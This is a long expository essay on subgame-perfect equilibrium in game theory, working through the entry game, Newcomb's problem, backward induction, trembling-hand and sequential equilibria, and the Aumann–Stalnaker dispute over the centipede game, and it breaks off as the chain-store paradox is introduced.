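# Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium and Why Policy-Level Decision Theories Reject It

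## Games in sequence, strategies and equilibrium

Subgame-perfect equilibrium is the standard test of rational play in games where players move one after another. A set of strategies, one for each player, is subgame-perfect if every player's strategy is optimal from each point of the game onward, including points that play will never reach. Economists use the test to distinguish threats and promises that a rational person would carry out from bluffs. Some philosophers and decision theorists reject it because they think a rational agent picks the way of acting that does best overall and sticks to it, even at a step where doing so leaves the agent worse off. One very small game illustrates most of the dispute.

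### Payoffs and the game tree

In game theory, a game is any situation in which one party's best action depends on what other parties do. Game theorists assign each player a number, called a payoff, for each way the game can end. A payoff measures how much the player wants that ending, which may not match how much money the player makes. If an action could lead to several endings, its expected utility is the average of their payoffs, weighted by probability. For example, a three-in-four chance of 1 and a one-in-four chance of −1 has an expected utility of 0.5, so a player with those payoffs prefers the gamble to a certain 0. Theorists choose the payoffs so that a player prefers one gamble to another exactly when its expected utility is higher.

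The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* stresses that a payoff has to include everything the player cares about. Pride, spite and concern for others all count. If a player chooses an act with a lower payoff because they would be ashamed to do otherwise, the original payoffs were wrong and the players were in a different game. The controversy concerns acts that lower a player's payoff even after the theorist has counted every such feeling, so appealing to those feelings can't resolve it.

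In the standard small example, an incumbent firm has a market to itself and an entrant is deciding whether to move in. David Kreps and Robert Wilson, in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), trace the game to the economist Reinhard Selten. The payoffs below come from *Sequential Games*, part of a game theory textbook from Bocconi University.

A game tree represents such a situation as decision points, called nodes, joined by branches. The entrant's node is at the top of this tree, with one branch for staying out and one for entering. If the entrant stays out, the game ends with 0 for the entrant and 2 for the incumbent. If the entrant enters, play moves to the incumbent's node, which also has two branches. The incumbent can fight by starting a price war, which gives the entrant −1 and the incumbent 0, or it can accommodate the entrant, which gives each firm 1. Both firms see every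 move and know the whole tree, including the payoffs.

### Why a strategy covers nodes its owner never expects to see

A strategy, or policy, is a function that assigns one available move to each node where a player might have to move (Apt and Simon, 2022, *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*). In the entry game, each firm has one node with two moves, so it has two strategies. The incumbent's are "fight if the entrant enters" and "accommodate if the entrant enters", and it has one of these strategies even if the entrant stays out and the incumbent never moves.

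The definition of a strategy also covers nodes that the player's own plan rules out. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, admits that "strategy" is an odd word for this, since an everyday plan doesn't include instructions for what to do after failing to follow it, but he uses a three-move game to show why those instructions are needed. Player 1 can stop at once, with payoffs (2, 0), where player 1's payoff is listed first, or continue. Player 2 can then stop, with payoffs (3, 1), or hand the move back to player 1, who then chooses between an ending with payoffs (1, 2) and one with payoffs (0, 0).

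Whether player 1 should stop at once depends on what player 1 would do at the last node. If player 1 would take the 1 there, player 2 will hand the move back to collect 2, so continuing is worth only 1 to player 1 and stopping is better. If player 1 would instead choose the ending where both get nothing, player 2 will stop at the middle node to be sure of 1, so continuing is worth 3 to player 1. An instruction for a node that play never reaches can therefore determine what happens at the nodes it does reach. In this game, player 1 does better with the instruction that would be worse to carry out, provided player 2 believes player 1 would follow it.

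### Nash equilibrium and the untested threat

One strategy for each player determines the whole course of play, so we can rewrite the game tree as a table. Each cell lists the entrant's payoff first.

| | Incumbent: fight if entry | Incumbent: accommodate if entry |
|---|---|---|
| **Entrant: stay out** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Entrant: enter** | −1, 0 | 1, 1 |

The tree lets the incumbent decide again once the entrant has moved, but the table leaves this out. For the table, *Sequential Games* suggests imagining that each player instructs a trustworthy agent, or writes a computer program, which then plays the strategy. Much of the later argument is about how much it matters whether the incumbent can decide again.

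A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player gains by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. In symbols, writing *s\** for the whole set, *s\*ᵢ* for player *i*'s part of it, *s\*₋ᵢ* for everyone else's and *uᵢ* for player *i*'s payoff, the condition is

*uᵢ(s\*ᵢ, s\*₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, s\*₋ᵢ)* for every player *i* and every alternative strategy *sᵢ*.

The entry game has four cells to check:

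- **Enter, accommodate.** The entrant would drop from 1 to 0 by staying out, and the incumbent from 1 to 0 by fighting. This is an equilibrium.
- **Stay out, fight.** The entrant would drop from 0 to −1 by entering. The incumbent gets 2 whichever strategy it has, so it cannot gain by switching. This is an equilibrium too.
- **Enter, fight.** Either firm would gain by switching, so this is not an equilibrium.
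- **Stay out, accommodate.** The entrant would gain by entering, so this is not one either.

These are the pure equilibria, those in which nobody randomises. If the incumbent would fight with probability *p*, entering is worth (1 − *p*) − *p*, or 1 − 2*p*, to the entrant. Staying out is therefore a best reply whenever *p* is at least one half, which adds a range of equilibria in which the entrant stays out and the incumbent would fight with at least that probability.

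Most game theorists object to the equilibrium in which the entrant stays out. The incumbent's plan to fight satisfies the Nash condition only because the entrant never enters, so the incumbent never has to carry it out. If the entrant did enter, the incumbent would get 0 from fighting and 1 from accommodating. An entrant that knows these payoffs and takes the incumbent to be rational in the ordinary sense should expect accommodation and enter. Subgame perfection requires a strategy to be optimal from every node onward, so it rules out this equilibrium and keeps the one with entry.

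Osborne arrives at the same suspicion by considering what players could learn from experience, rather than by deduction. He treats an equilibrium as a settled pattern among firms that have played many times and learned what to expect of one another. Entrants that always stay out never see an incumbent respond, so they could not have learned that incumbents fight. If entrants occasionally go in by mistake or as an experiment, they can learn, but the incumbent does better by accommodating each time, so a habit of fighting would not last. Announcing beforehand that it will fight does not help the incumbent, since the announcement changes none of its payoffs. It would help if the incumbent could bind itself in advance, but the game tree contains no such move.

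Selten himself, in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1974), wrote of a "disturbing disagreement" between plausible behaviour and game-theoretical reasoning in a longer game made up of such encounters.

### The question

Is the incumbent who would fight irrational, given that being such an incumbent keeps the entrant out?

Two ways of comparing the incumbent's payoffs favor different strategies. Within a row of the table, where the entrant's move is held constant, accommodating is never worse for the incumbent than fighting and is sometimes better. But if entrants can tell what kind of incumbent they face, they stay out against fighters and enter against accommodators. The comparison then runs diagonally across the table, and a fighter gets 2 while an accommodator gets 1.

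The diagonal comparison requires the entrant to be a predictor, a party that forecasts an agent's choice or policy and acts on the forecast beforehand. The forecast need not be perfect. Suppose the entrant identifies either kind of incumbent, fighter or accommodator, correctly with probability *q*, and stays out when it expects a fight. A fighter then gets 2 with probability *q* and 0 otherwise, an average of 2*q*. An accommodator gets 1 with probability *q* and 2 otherwise, an average of 2 − *q*. The fighter does better on average once *q* exceeds two thirds. If entrants cannot read incumbents at all, being a fighter has no advantage.

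### Causes, evidence and Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists have argued for over fifty years about whether an agent should reason along the row or along the diagonal, mostly using a puzzle that has a predictor instead of a second firm. The physicist William Newcomb devised it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. The agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A highly reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that one, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both.

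| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by how good the agent should expect things to be on learning that the act has taken place. It weights each outcome by the probability of the relevant state *given the act*, so EU(*A*) = Σ P(*S* | *A*) · *u*(*A*, *S*). In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz calculates this for an agent who is 95 per cent confident in the predictor. Taking one box has an expected utility of 0.95 × 1,000,000, or 950,000, and taking both has an expected utility of 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000, or 51,000. If utility is proportional to money, taking one box has the higher expected utility at any accuracy above 50.05 per cent.

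Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it would cause. The agent considers the ways the world might be that the act cannot influence, and weights each by a probability that does not depend on the act: EU(*A*) = Σ P(*K*) · *u*(*A*, *K*), where each *K* is one such way. In Newcomb's problem, the money is already either in the opaque box or not. If *x* is the probability that it is there, taking only the opaque box is worth $1,000,000*x* and taking both boxes is worth $1,000,000*x* + $1,000, so taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of *x*.

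Defenders of one-boxing point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million dollars, while people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. Causal theorists reply that the one-boxers were lucky in what the predictor offered them, and that each would have left with $1,000 more by taking both boxes. A friend who could see into the opaque box would advise taking both, whatever was in it.

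Nozick distrusted the evidential sum because of a case about inheritance, which he restated in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). A man may have inherited a gene that kills its carriers in their middle thirties and also inclines them towards scholarship. He would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he chooses baseball because that choice would be evidence that he lacks the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the man's choice cannot change who his father was. But he added that a clear verdict in one case does not require the same verdict in another that merely resembles it. One-boxers can reasonably appeal to this caution, because in Newcomb's problem the earlier event is a forecast of the choice itself.

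The argument over Newcomb's problem remains unsettled. Of the first 148 letters *Scientific American* received from readers trying to resolve it, 89 favoured one box and 37 both. A 2020 survey of professional philosophers, cited in the Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem*, found more support for taking both boxes (39.0 per cent) than for taking one (31.2 per cent).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* also describes an intermediate position. A causal decision theorist can grant that someone who expects to meet the predictor would be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, and still hold that taking one box is irrational when the moment comes. In the entry game, it would likewise be rational for the incumbent to become the kind of firm that fights, even though fighting would be irrational. The incumbent is even better placed than the one-boxer,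 who gives up the $1,000 every time, because an incumbent whose disposition entrants read correctly never has to fight.

Fighting is also harder to defend than one-boxing because the incumbent moves after seeing the entrant come in, whereas the one-boxer chooses without knowing what is in the opaque box. Once the entrant is in, the incumbent's choice is no longer evidence about a forecast, so the evidential and causal sums are both 1 for accommodating and 0 for fighting. Someone who thinks one-boxing is rational therefore has no reason yet to think that fighting is. To defend fighting, a theorist has to rank whole policies by the probabilities the incumbent had before the entrant moved, and call fighting right because the best policy prescribes it.

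## What subgame perfection requires

The usual objection to the equilibrium in which the entrant stays out is that the incumbent plans an action it would not want to take. Subgame perfection turns this objection into a test for any game tree.

### Subgames and the definition

If the players see every move, each node where someone has to move starts a subgame, which is a game in its own right made up of that node, everything below it and the payoffs at the ends. The entry game has two subgames. One is the whole game, and the other starts at the incumbent's node, where the incumbent chooses between fighting, for a payoff of 0, and accommodating, for a payoff of 1.

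When some moves are hidden, a player may be unable to tell which of several nodes play has reached. Game theorists group those nodes into an information set, and the player has to choose the same way at all of them. According to Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, a subgame must start at a node that is an information set by itself and must contain the whole of every information set it touches. Otherwise a player inside the supposed subgame might not know whether they were in it.

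Any strategy for the whole game contains a strategy for each subgame, which consists of its instructions for the nodes there. A set of strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if the strategies it contains for each subgame form a Nash equilibrium of that subgame. For games without hidden moves, van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, expresses this as an inequality. Let *uᵢ(s | h)* be player *i*'s expected payoff when play starts at node *h* and everyone follows *s* from there. Then *s\** is subgame-perfect if

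*uᵢ(s\*ᵢ, s\*₋ᵢ | h) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, s\*₋ᵢ | h)* for every player *i*, every node *h* and every alternative strategy *sᵢ*.

The Nash condition is the same inequality, but only for the node where the game begins.

### Backward induction

Apt and Simon give an algorithm that finds subgame-perfect strategies by working backward from the end of the tree. It finds a node whose branches all lead straight to endings, selects the ending that is best for the player who moves there, and records that move in the player's strategy. It then replaces the node with the payoffs of that ending and repeats these steps in the smaller tree until no decisions are left.

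The entry game takes two rounds:

1. At the incumbent's node, accommodating gives the incumbent 1 and fighting gives it 0. Record "accommodate" and replace the node with the payoffs (1, 1).
2. The entrant now faces a choice between 0 from staying out and 1 from entering. Record "enter".

The procedure leaves only the equilibrium with entry. It removes every equilibrium in which the entrant stays out and the incumbent would fight with a probability of at least one half, including the one in which the incumbent would certainly fight. These fail because any chance of fighting lowers the incumbent's expected payoff in its own subgame below 1.

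Every finite game without hidden moves has at least one subgame-perfect equilibrium. Backward induction always finds one, because a finite list of moves has a best one and each round leaves fewer decisions to make. The procedure involves a choice only when moves tie, and Apt and Simon prove that resolving the ties in every possible way yields all the subgame-perfect equilibria and nothing else. If no player is ever indifferent between two endings, there is exactly one. Ties can make a threat credible. If the incumbent's payoff from accommodating were also 0, fighting would be as good as accommodating once the entrant was in, so the equilibrium with the threat would be subgame perfect.

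Finite games with hidden moves also have subgame-perfect equilibria, provided that players can randomise. The proof replaces each subgame with the payoffs of one of its Nash equilibria, working up from the smallest. Existence is harder to guarantee when players have infinitely many moves, and it can depend on how a player breaks a tie. In an example from van Damme, player 1 picks a number *x* between 0 and 1, and player 2 sees it and picks *y* in the same range. Player 1 gets *xy* and player 2 gets (1 − *x*)*y*. Player 2 wants *y* = 1 whenever *x* is below 1, and is indifferent when *x* is exactly 1. If player 2 would choose a *y* below 1 in that case, player 1 would want the largest *x* below 1, which does not exist. An equilibrium therefore requires player 2 to break the tie in player 1's favour by choosing *y* = 1. In some well-behaved infinite games, no way of breaking ties produces an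 equilibrium.

### The one-step test

In a finite game without hidden moves, a set of strategies is subgame-perfect exactly when no player, at any node, could gain by changing the move at that node alone and then going back to the original strategy. This means we don't have to compare each strategy with every alternative at every node, as the definition seems to require. A player with ten nodes and two moves at each has 1,024 strategies, but only ten checks are needed.

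To see why this works, suppose a strategy passes the one-step test, but the player could still gain in some subgame by changing several moves together. After the last change along any path, the new strategy agrees with the old one, so at that node the player has changed only a single move. Because the original strategy passes the test, that change gains nothing there, and the player can undo it without losing anything. The remaining changes are still profitable together, and the same argument applies to the last of those. Eventually one change is left that is profitable by itself, which contradicts the assumption that the strategy passed. This argument needs a last change, but *Sequential Games* extends the result to many games that can go on forever.

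### Credible threats

In the standard sense, a threat or promise is credible if its maker would have an interest in carrying it out when the time came. Gul (1997), in *A Nobel Prize for Game Theorists*, illustrates this with two brothers. The older brother has grabbed the younger one's toy, and the younger one threatens to complain to their parents. The parents respond to any complaint by taking away all the toys from both boys. Since complaining would leave the younger brother worse off too, the older one ignores the threat and keeps the toy.

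Harsh threats can still be credible. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose they get 2 each when both cooperate and 1 each when both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. They play forever, and each values a payoff in the next round at δ times its value now. Both plan to cooperate until someone defects and then to defect forever. Cooperating throughout is worth 2/(1 − δ), and defecting now is worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ), so cooperating is at least as good when δ is one half or more. After a defection, each player also does best to carry out the punishment, because cooperating with someone who always defects yields 0 instead of 1. The threat to defect forever is therefore credible, unlike the incumbent's threat to start a price war.

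### What Selten wanted in 1965

Selten recalls in the autobiographical note *Reinhard Selten* that he ran experiments in the early 1960s on a market with a few competing firms and "demand inertia", meaning that a firm's current sales depend partly on past prices. The full model was too hard to analyse, so he solved a simpler version. He found one equilibrium that seemed natural, but the game had many others, so he defined subgame perfection to describe what distinguished his. He did not expect other economists to cite the 1965 paper almost exclusively for that definition.

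Subgame perfection changed how economists thought about entry. According to Gul, economists before 1965 assumed that incumbents kept out competitors by holding prices low, without asking why a competitor would expect prices to stay low after it entered.

Selten soon saw that his definition missed some cases. Suppose the entrant can stay out, open a large store or open a small one, and the incumbent learns only that some store has opened. A large store gives both firms the same payoffs as entry did before. A small store differs only in that the entrant gets 0.5 instead of 1 if the incumbent accommodates. The incumbent's two nodes now form a single information set, so the only subgame is the whole game. Staying out, together with the plan to fight, is a Nash equilibrium and therefore subgame-perfect, even though fighting lowers the incumbent's payoff by 1 whichever store the entrant opened.

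The earlier result returns if the tree is changed slightly so that the entrant first decides whether to enter and then separately chooses the size of the store. The firms can still reach the same outcomes, but a subgame now starts at the entrant's second decision, and in its only equilibrium the incumbent accommodates. Van Damme makes a similar point by comparing a tree with its table. Both describe the same options and payoffs, but they have different subgame-perfect equilibria.

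### Trembles

In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), Selten called his earlier use of the word "perfect" premature. He renamed the old concept "subgame perfect" and introduced a stricter one, now known as trembling-hand perfection. It assumes that players sometimes make mistakes, so every available move at every information set has at least a small probability. A set of strategies is perfect in the new sense if its intended moves are optimal against every member of some sequence of these error-prone versions of it, in which the errors shrink towards zero.

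In the original entry game, suppose the entrant intends to stay out but enters by mistake with probability ε. Planning to fight is then worth 2(1 − ε) to the incumbent, and planning to accommodate is worth 2(1 − ε) + ε. Accommodating is better by ε, however small ε is. The two plans tie only when the entrant never errs, and that tie is why the threat could be part of a Nash equilibrium. The same calculation rules out the threat when the entrant can choose between two store sizes, if ε is the total probability of opening either by mistake.

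Trembles give a player a reason, before play begins, to care about nodes it does not expect to reach, because a bad instruction for such a node now slightly lowers the player's expected payoff. Hillas and Kohlberg also describe trembles as a little uncertainty about what the other players will do, so they need not be literal mistakes.

But the calculation above assumes that the entrant's intention stays the same when the incumbent's plan changes. Suppose instead that the entrant knows the incumbent's plan, intends the best reply to it, and makes the wrong move with probability ε. The payoffs are the same as for an entrant that identifies incumbents correctly with probability 1 − ε, so fighting is the better plan whenever ε is below one third. Trembles therefore count against the plan to fight only if the plan doesn't affect what the entrant intends.

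Selten's method also treats each player as a set of agents, one for each information set, who all share the player's payoffs. An agent therefore has to allow for errors by the player's later agents as well as by opponents. Hillas and Kohlberg describe an example by Jean-François Mertens in which this leads to an odd result. Two people agree about the right decision and vote on which of them should make it. If each votes for the other, the right decision follows automatically, and if each votes for themselves, a coin toss settles who decides. Each would feel slightly worse about a bad decision if they had made it themselves. In every trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, at least one person votes for the other, even though voting for oneself and then deciding correctly seems perfectly sensible. This is because at least one of them must be at least as likely to slip as the other, and that person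 does better to hand the decision over. Van Damme's variant avoids this by having players allow for other people's mistakes but not for their own future ones.

### Hidden moves and beliefs

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, handled hidden moves by adding beliefs. At each information set, the player to move assigns a probability to each node. A sequential equilibrium consists of strategies and beliefs, where the beliefs are consistent with the strategies. Each player's strategy must be optimal from every information set onward, given the beliefs there and the other players' strategies.

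With the two sizes of store, the incumbent's beliefs make no difference, because accommodating is better against both. Beliefs matter if the payoffs change so that fighting a small store gives the incumbent 1 and accommodating one gives it 0. If the incumbent assigns probability *m* to the store being large, accommodating has an expected payoff of *m* and fighting has an expected payoff of 1 − *m*, so it should fight whenever *m* is below one half. Whether the threat is credible then depends on what the incumbent would believe if someone entered unexpectedly.

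Bayes' rule determines these beliefs at any information set that has positive probability under the strategies, but it is undefined after an event with probability zero. Kreps and Wilson again use small errors to handle this case. They call a belief consistent if it is the limit of beliefs calculated from error-prone strategies as the errors shrink to zero. If the entrant is always twice as likely to open a large store by mistake as a small one, *m* is two thirds.

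Kreps and Wilson also offered a more basic justification for this requirement, claiming that any consistent belief could come from supposing that the players had followed some other set of strategies. Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, showed that this claim was false, though Hillas and Kohlberg cite later work that makes the requirement look more natural. Every sequential equilibrium is subgame-perfect, and for almost all payoffs the sequential equilibria prescribe the same strategies as the trembling-hand perfect ones.

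### What the condition adds to Nash equilibrium

Nash equilibrium already requires optimal moves wherever play goes. Suppose play reaches a node with probability π, and the player there could gain *g* by acting differently from that point on. This change would raise the player's expected payoff for the whole game by π*g*. If π is positive, the original strategy is not a best reply, so it is not part of a Nash equilibrium. If π is zero, the change adds nothing to that expected payoff, however large *g* is. Slantchev (2008) concludes in *Perfect Equilibria in Extensive Form Games* that a Nash equilibrium that reaches every information set with positive probability is optimal at all of them.

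Subgame perfection adds requirements to Nash equilibrium only at unreached nodes. An incumbent whose threat always works never has to carry it out, so it never lowers its own payoff by doing so. Critics of the threat object to what the incumbent would do if the threat failed.

Promises are different because the cost of keeping them arises in the course of play. Suppose one person helps another in return for a promise to repay the favour. If the helper's strategy stays the same, the person who promised would gain by not repaying, so helping and repaying do not form even a Nash equilibrium. A theory that tells people to keep such promises disagrees with Nash equilibrium as well as with subgame perfection.

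### What it assumes about an agent

When theorists use the condition as a standard of rational choice, they make several assumptions about how an agent should evaluate its options:

- The agent judges each choice only by what can happen after it. Van Damme reports Selten's reason, which is that the rest of the game becomes strategically irrelevant once play has reached a subgame. Philosophers call this principle separability, and some of them reject it.
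- The agent treats earlier moves as fixed. An incumbent facing a new competitor compares 0 with 1. It does not consider that the competitor might have stayed away from a different kind of incumbent.
- The agent assumes that other players' strategies do not vary with its own. In the inequality that defines subgame perfection, *s\*₋ᵢ* is the same on both sides.

The players must also keep expecting rational play after a move that no rational player should have made. Robert Aumann proved that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome in games without ties, but critics doubt that players could still have that knowledge after such a move.

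These assumptions are harmless for someone who decides alone against chance, maximises expected utility and updates probabilities in the usual way. A plan that is best at the start is then also best at every point it might lead to. Hillas and Kohlberg describe backward induction as the extension of this principle to several people. The principle becomes controversial when someone else responds to the plan itself, as entrants do if they can read an incumbent's policy before they move.

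A defender of subgame perfection can reply that the tree is then wrong, and that the correct one would begin with the incumbent adopting a policy that the entrant can see. If adopting a policy bound the incumbent, backward induction would recommend a policy of fighting, since it gives the incumbent a payoff of 2 instead of 1. But the original tree gives the incumbent a fresh choice after entry, and an incumbent that isn't bound does have that choice. The disagreement is about which option a rational incumbent would choose after entry.

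### A condition on sets of strategies

Subgame perfection applies to a set of strategies, one for each player. Whether one player's strategy can be part of a subgame-perfect set can depend on the other players' strategies, so finding that a set is not subgame perfect does not by itself show who made a mistake, or whether anyone did.

A game in *Sequential Games* shows how this can happen. Ann can take an outside option that gives 2 to her and 2 to Bob, or go on to a second stage, where they choose simultaneously between two activities. If both choose the first activity, Ann gets 3 and Bob gets 1. If both choose the second, the payoffs are reversed. If they choose differently, both get nothing. Suppose Ann declines the outside option and chooses the first activity because she expects Bob to do the same, while Bob chooses the second because he expects Ann to choose it. Each player's strategy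 is optimal at every point given that player's expectations. The pair of strategies is not subgame-perfect, however, because each player would have done better in the second stage by matching the other's choice.

The textbook therefore separates two requirements. Each player's strategy must be optimal from every point in the game onward, given what that player expects the others to do, and those expectations must be correct. Ann and Bob fail only the second, and being wrong about another person is not in itself irrational.

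The incumbent that would fight fails the first requirement. Nobody moves after it, so once the entrant is in, no expectation about another player could give fighting a higher payoff than accommodating. Calling this incumbent irrational requires the further premise that a rational agent must choose, at each node, the action with the highest payoff from there on. The definition of subgame-perfect equilibrium uses that standard to select sets of strategies, but it doesn't show that a single agent must follow the standard.

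## Whether common knowledge of rationality leads to backward induction

A more ambitious defence of subgame perfection assumes common knowledge of rationality, which means that the players are all rational, all know that they are, all know that they know it, and so on without end. Aumann's *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) proves that this assumption implies the backward-induction outcome.

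### Aumann's theorem on a four-node game

The theorem's defenders and critics usually argue about the centipede game, in which two players take turns and each can stop the game or continue. The game comes from Rosenthal's *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (1981). The version below uses payoffs from Aumann's *On the Centipede Game* (1998).

| Node | Player to move | Payoffs if that player stops (Ann, Bob) |
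|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | 2, 1 |
| 2 | Bob | 1, 4 |
| 3 | Ann | 4, 3 |
| 4 | Bob | 3, 6 |
| End, if Bob continues at node 4 | none | 6, 5 |

Every time a player continues, the sum of the two payoffs grows by 2, but that player gets 1 less than by stopping if the game ends at the next step. By backward induction, Ann stops at once, for payoffs of 2 and 1, although both players would get more if the game ended at node 3 or later.

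Aumann describes what the players know by means of a set of possible states. Each state specifies a strategy for every player, and each player may be unable to distinguish some states from others. A player knows something if it is true in every state that the player cannot rule out, and all players know their own strategies. Player *i* is rational if there is no node where *i* moves, and no alternative strategy, such that *i* knows the alternative would give a higher payoff from that node on. Writing *Kᵢ* for "player *i* knows that" and *s* for the strategies in the actual state, this means

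not *Kᵢ* [ *uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ | v) > uᵢ(s | v)* ] for every node *v* of player *i* and every alternative strategy *tᵢ*.

This definition only requires players to avoid strategies they know to be worse, but it applies even at nodes they know the game will never reach. Aumann calls it substantive rationality.

In the four-node game, the proof runs as follows:

1. At node 4, stopping gives Bob 6 and continuing gives him 5. Bob is rational, so his strategy is to stop there.
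2. Ann knows that Bob is rational, so she knows he would stop at node 4. At node 3 she therefore gets 4 by stopping and 3 by continuing, and her strategy is to stop.
3. Bob knows that Ann is rational and that she knows he is. He can work out step 2, so at node 2 he compares 4 with 3 and his strategy is to stop.
4. Ann knows everything Bob used in step 3. At node 1 she compares 2 with 1, and she stops.

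Each step back requires another layer of knowledge, and common knowledge provides enough layers for a game of any length. Apt and Simon prove the general result for every finite game without hidden moves or ties.

### What Bob should think if Ann continues

If Bob also knows everything Ann used in step 4, he can predict that she will stop at node 1. If she continues, he has to give up something he thought he knew. Perhaps Ann isn't rational, or she doubts that he is. Bob therefore cannot know both that rationality is common knowledge and that play has reached his node. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* attributes this argument to Cristina Bicchieri and Philip Reny. Reny also argued that common knowledge of rationality is consistent only in trivial games, where the backward-induction path passes through every node.

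In *Backward Induction and Common Knowledge*, Binmore objects that the theorem leaves out the reason a rational player should stay on the path. Ann has a reason to stop at node 1 only if continuing would turn out worse, which depends on how Bob would respond. But Bob would be responding to a move that is irrational according to the theory, and he would be foolish to ignore that when predicting what Ann will do next.

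Even a modest chance that the other player will continue can change the result. If Bob continues at node 2, he gets 3 if Ann then stops, and 6 if she continues and he stops at node 4. He should therefore give up the 4 he would get by stopping at node 2 if he thinks the probability that she would continue is above one third. At node 1, continuing gives Ann 1 if Bob stops and at least 4 if he continues, provided she makes the best move at node 3. She too should continue if she thinks the probability that he would continue is above one third. A rational Ann might therefore continue because she expects her move to make Bob unsure about her. But if that is why she continued, the move isn't evidence that she is irrational. Bob has to explain her move somehow, and the assumption that both players are rational doesn't give him an explanation.

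Defenders of backward induction reply that Bob can conclude that something went wrong at node 1, without explaining it, and still be sure that everyone will be rational from node 2 onward. Balkenborg and Winter, in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, show that the argument requires each player to know only that players are rational at later nodes. Selten's trembles fit this view, since a mistake at one node doesn't predict a mistake at the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes assuming later rationality as acceptable after a single deviation but less so when deviations are frequent or systematic. In a centipede game with a hundred nodes, Ann might have continued forty times, and Bob would still have to be certain that she would stop at her next move.

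Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, prefer a weaker assumption, common certainty of rationality, which gives a weaker result. A player is certain of something if they assign it probability 1, and unlike knowledge, certainty can be mistaken. Dekel and Gul show that this assumption corresponds to a two-stage procedure. The first stage is carried out once and removes every strategy that has an alternative that never does worse and sometimes does better. The second repeatedly removes every strategy that does worse than some alternative, possibly randomised, whatever the other player does. In the four-node game, this procedure removes Bob's plan to continue at node 4, then Ann's plan to continue at both of her nodes, and then nothing more. Ann may stop at once or plan to stop at node 3, and Bob may stop at node 2 or plan to stop at node 4, so the game can end at any of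 the first three nodes.

### Two readings of "if play reached this node"

Aumann and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker discussed this question at a conference round table in 1998. According to Halpern's *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, Aumann stated the theorem that common knowledge of substantive rationality implies the backward-induction solution, and Stalnaker then stated the theorem that it does not. Both men appeared to be using the same definitions, yet each theorem was correct.

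Halpern illustrates the difference with a game in which Ann and Bob always get the same payoff. Ann can stop for 2 each or continue. Bob can then stop for 1 each or continue. Ann then chooses between stopping for 0 each and continuing for 3 each. Both players continue throughout under backward induction, and they each get 3.

Now suppose that Ann in fact stops at once. She would continue at the third node if play got there, Bob would stop at the second, and both players know all of this. Ann's choice is rational because she expects only 1 if she continues. The theorists disagree about whether Bob's plan is rational:

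- **Aumann's reading.** Bob's plan should be judged by what he actually knows. He knows that Ann would continue at the third node, so at the second node he would get 3 by continuing and only 1 by stopping. His plan is irrational, and common knowledge of rationality fails.
- **Stalnaker's reading.** Bob's plan should be judged by what he would believe if Ann had continued. He would just have seen her do something he was sure she would not do, so he might reasonably fear that she would also stop at the third node and leave them both with nothing. His plan to stop is then rational. Rationality is common knowledge, and the players still miss the backward-induction outcome.

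Halpern builds a single model in which both theorems hold. Aumann's result follows if a surprise never leads players to consider new possibilities about how the others will play the rest of the game. Stalnaker's result follows without that restriction. Binmore later accepted, in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012), that Aumann's claim can be justified if "knowledge" is suitably reinterpreted. The remaining disagreement is about how people should revise their beliefs after a surprise, which neither theorem settles.

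Aumann also gave an argument for the centipede game that avoids the disputed reading. He requires players to be rational only at nodes that play reaches, which he calls material rationality, and assumes that this is common knowledge at the start. Suppose node 3 were the last node that play could reach under this assumption. If play reached it, Bob would have known at node 2 that Ann was going to stop at node 3. Stopping at node 2 would have given him 4 instead of 3, so he would have stopped, and play could not have reached node 3. A similar argument rules out every node except node 1 as the last that play could reach.

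This shortcut fails in the entry game. An incumbent that plans to fight is materially rational as long as the entrant stays out, because play never reaches the incumbent's node. The entrant can stay out because it knows about the plan, and both firms' material rationality can be common knowledge.

Bonanno's *Behavior and deliberation in perfect-information games* (2018) derives backward-induction outcomes without specifying what anyone would do at unreached nodes. In his model, each player who actually moves has beliefs about what would follow each available action. One condition is that the first player believes that, whatever she does, the next player will be rational, have true beliefs, be certain of what follows, and believe the same about the players after that. This avoids a theory of how beliefs change, but the first player must still be confident that an unexpected move by her would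 not make the next player less confident in her.

### The chain-store paradox

Selten's chain-store game raises the same problem in a more practical setting. A chain has branches in 20 towns, each with one potential competitor. The competitors decide in turn whether to enter, and each sees everything that happened earlier. With the payoffs Rosenthal reports, a competitor gets 1 by staying out, 2 if it enters and the chain cooperates, and 0 if it enters and the chain fights. In each town, the chain gets 5 if the competitor stays out, 2 if the chain cooperates with an entrant, and 0 if it fights one. The chain wants the largest total.

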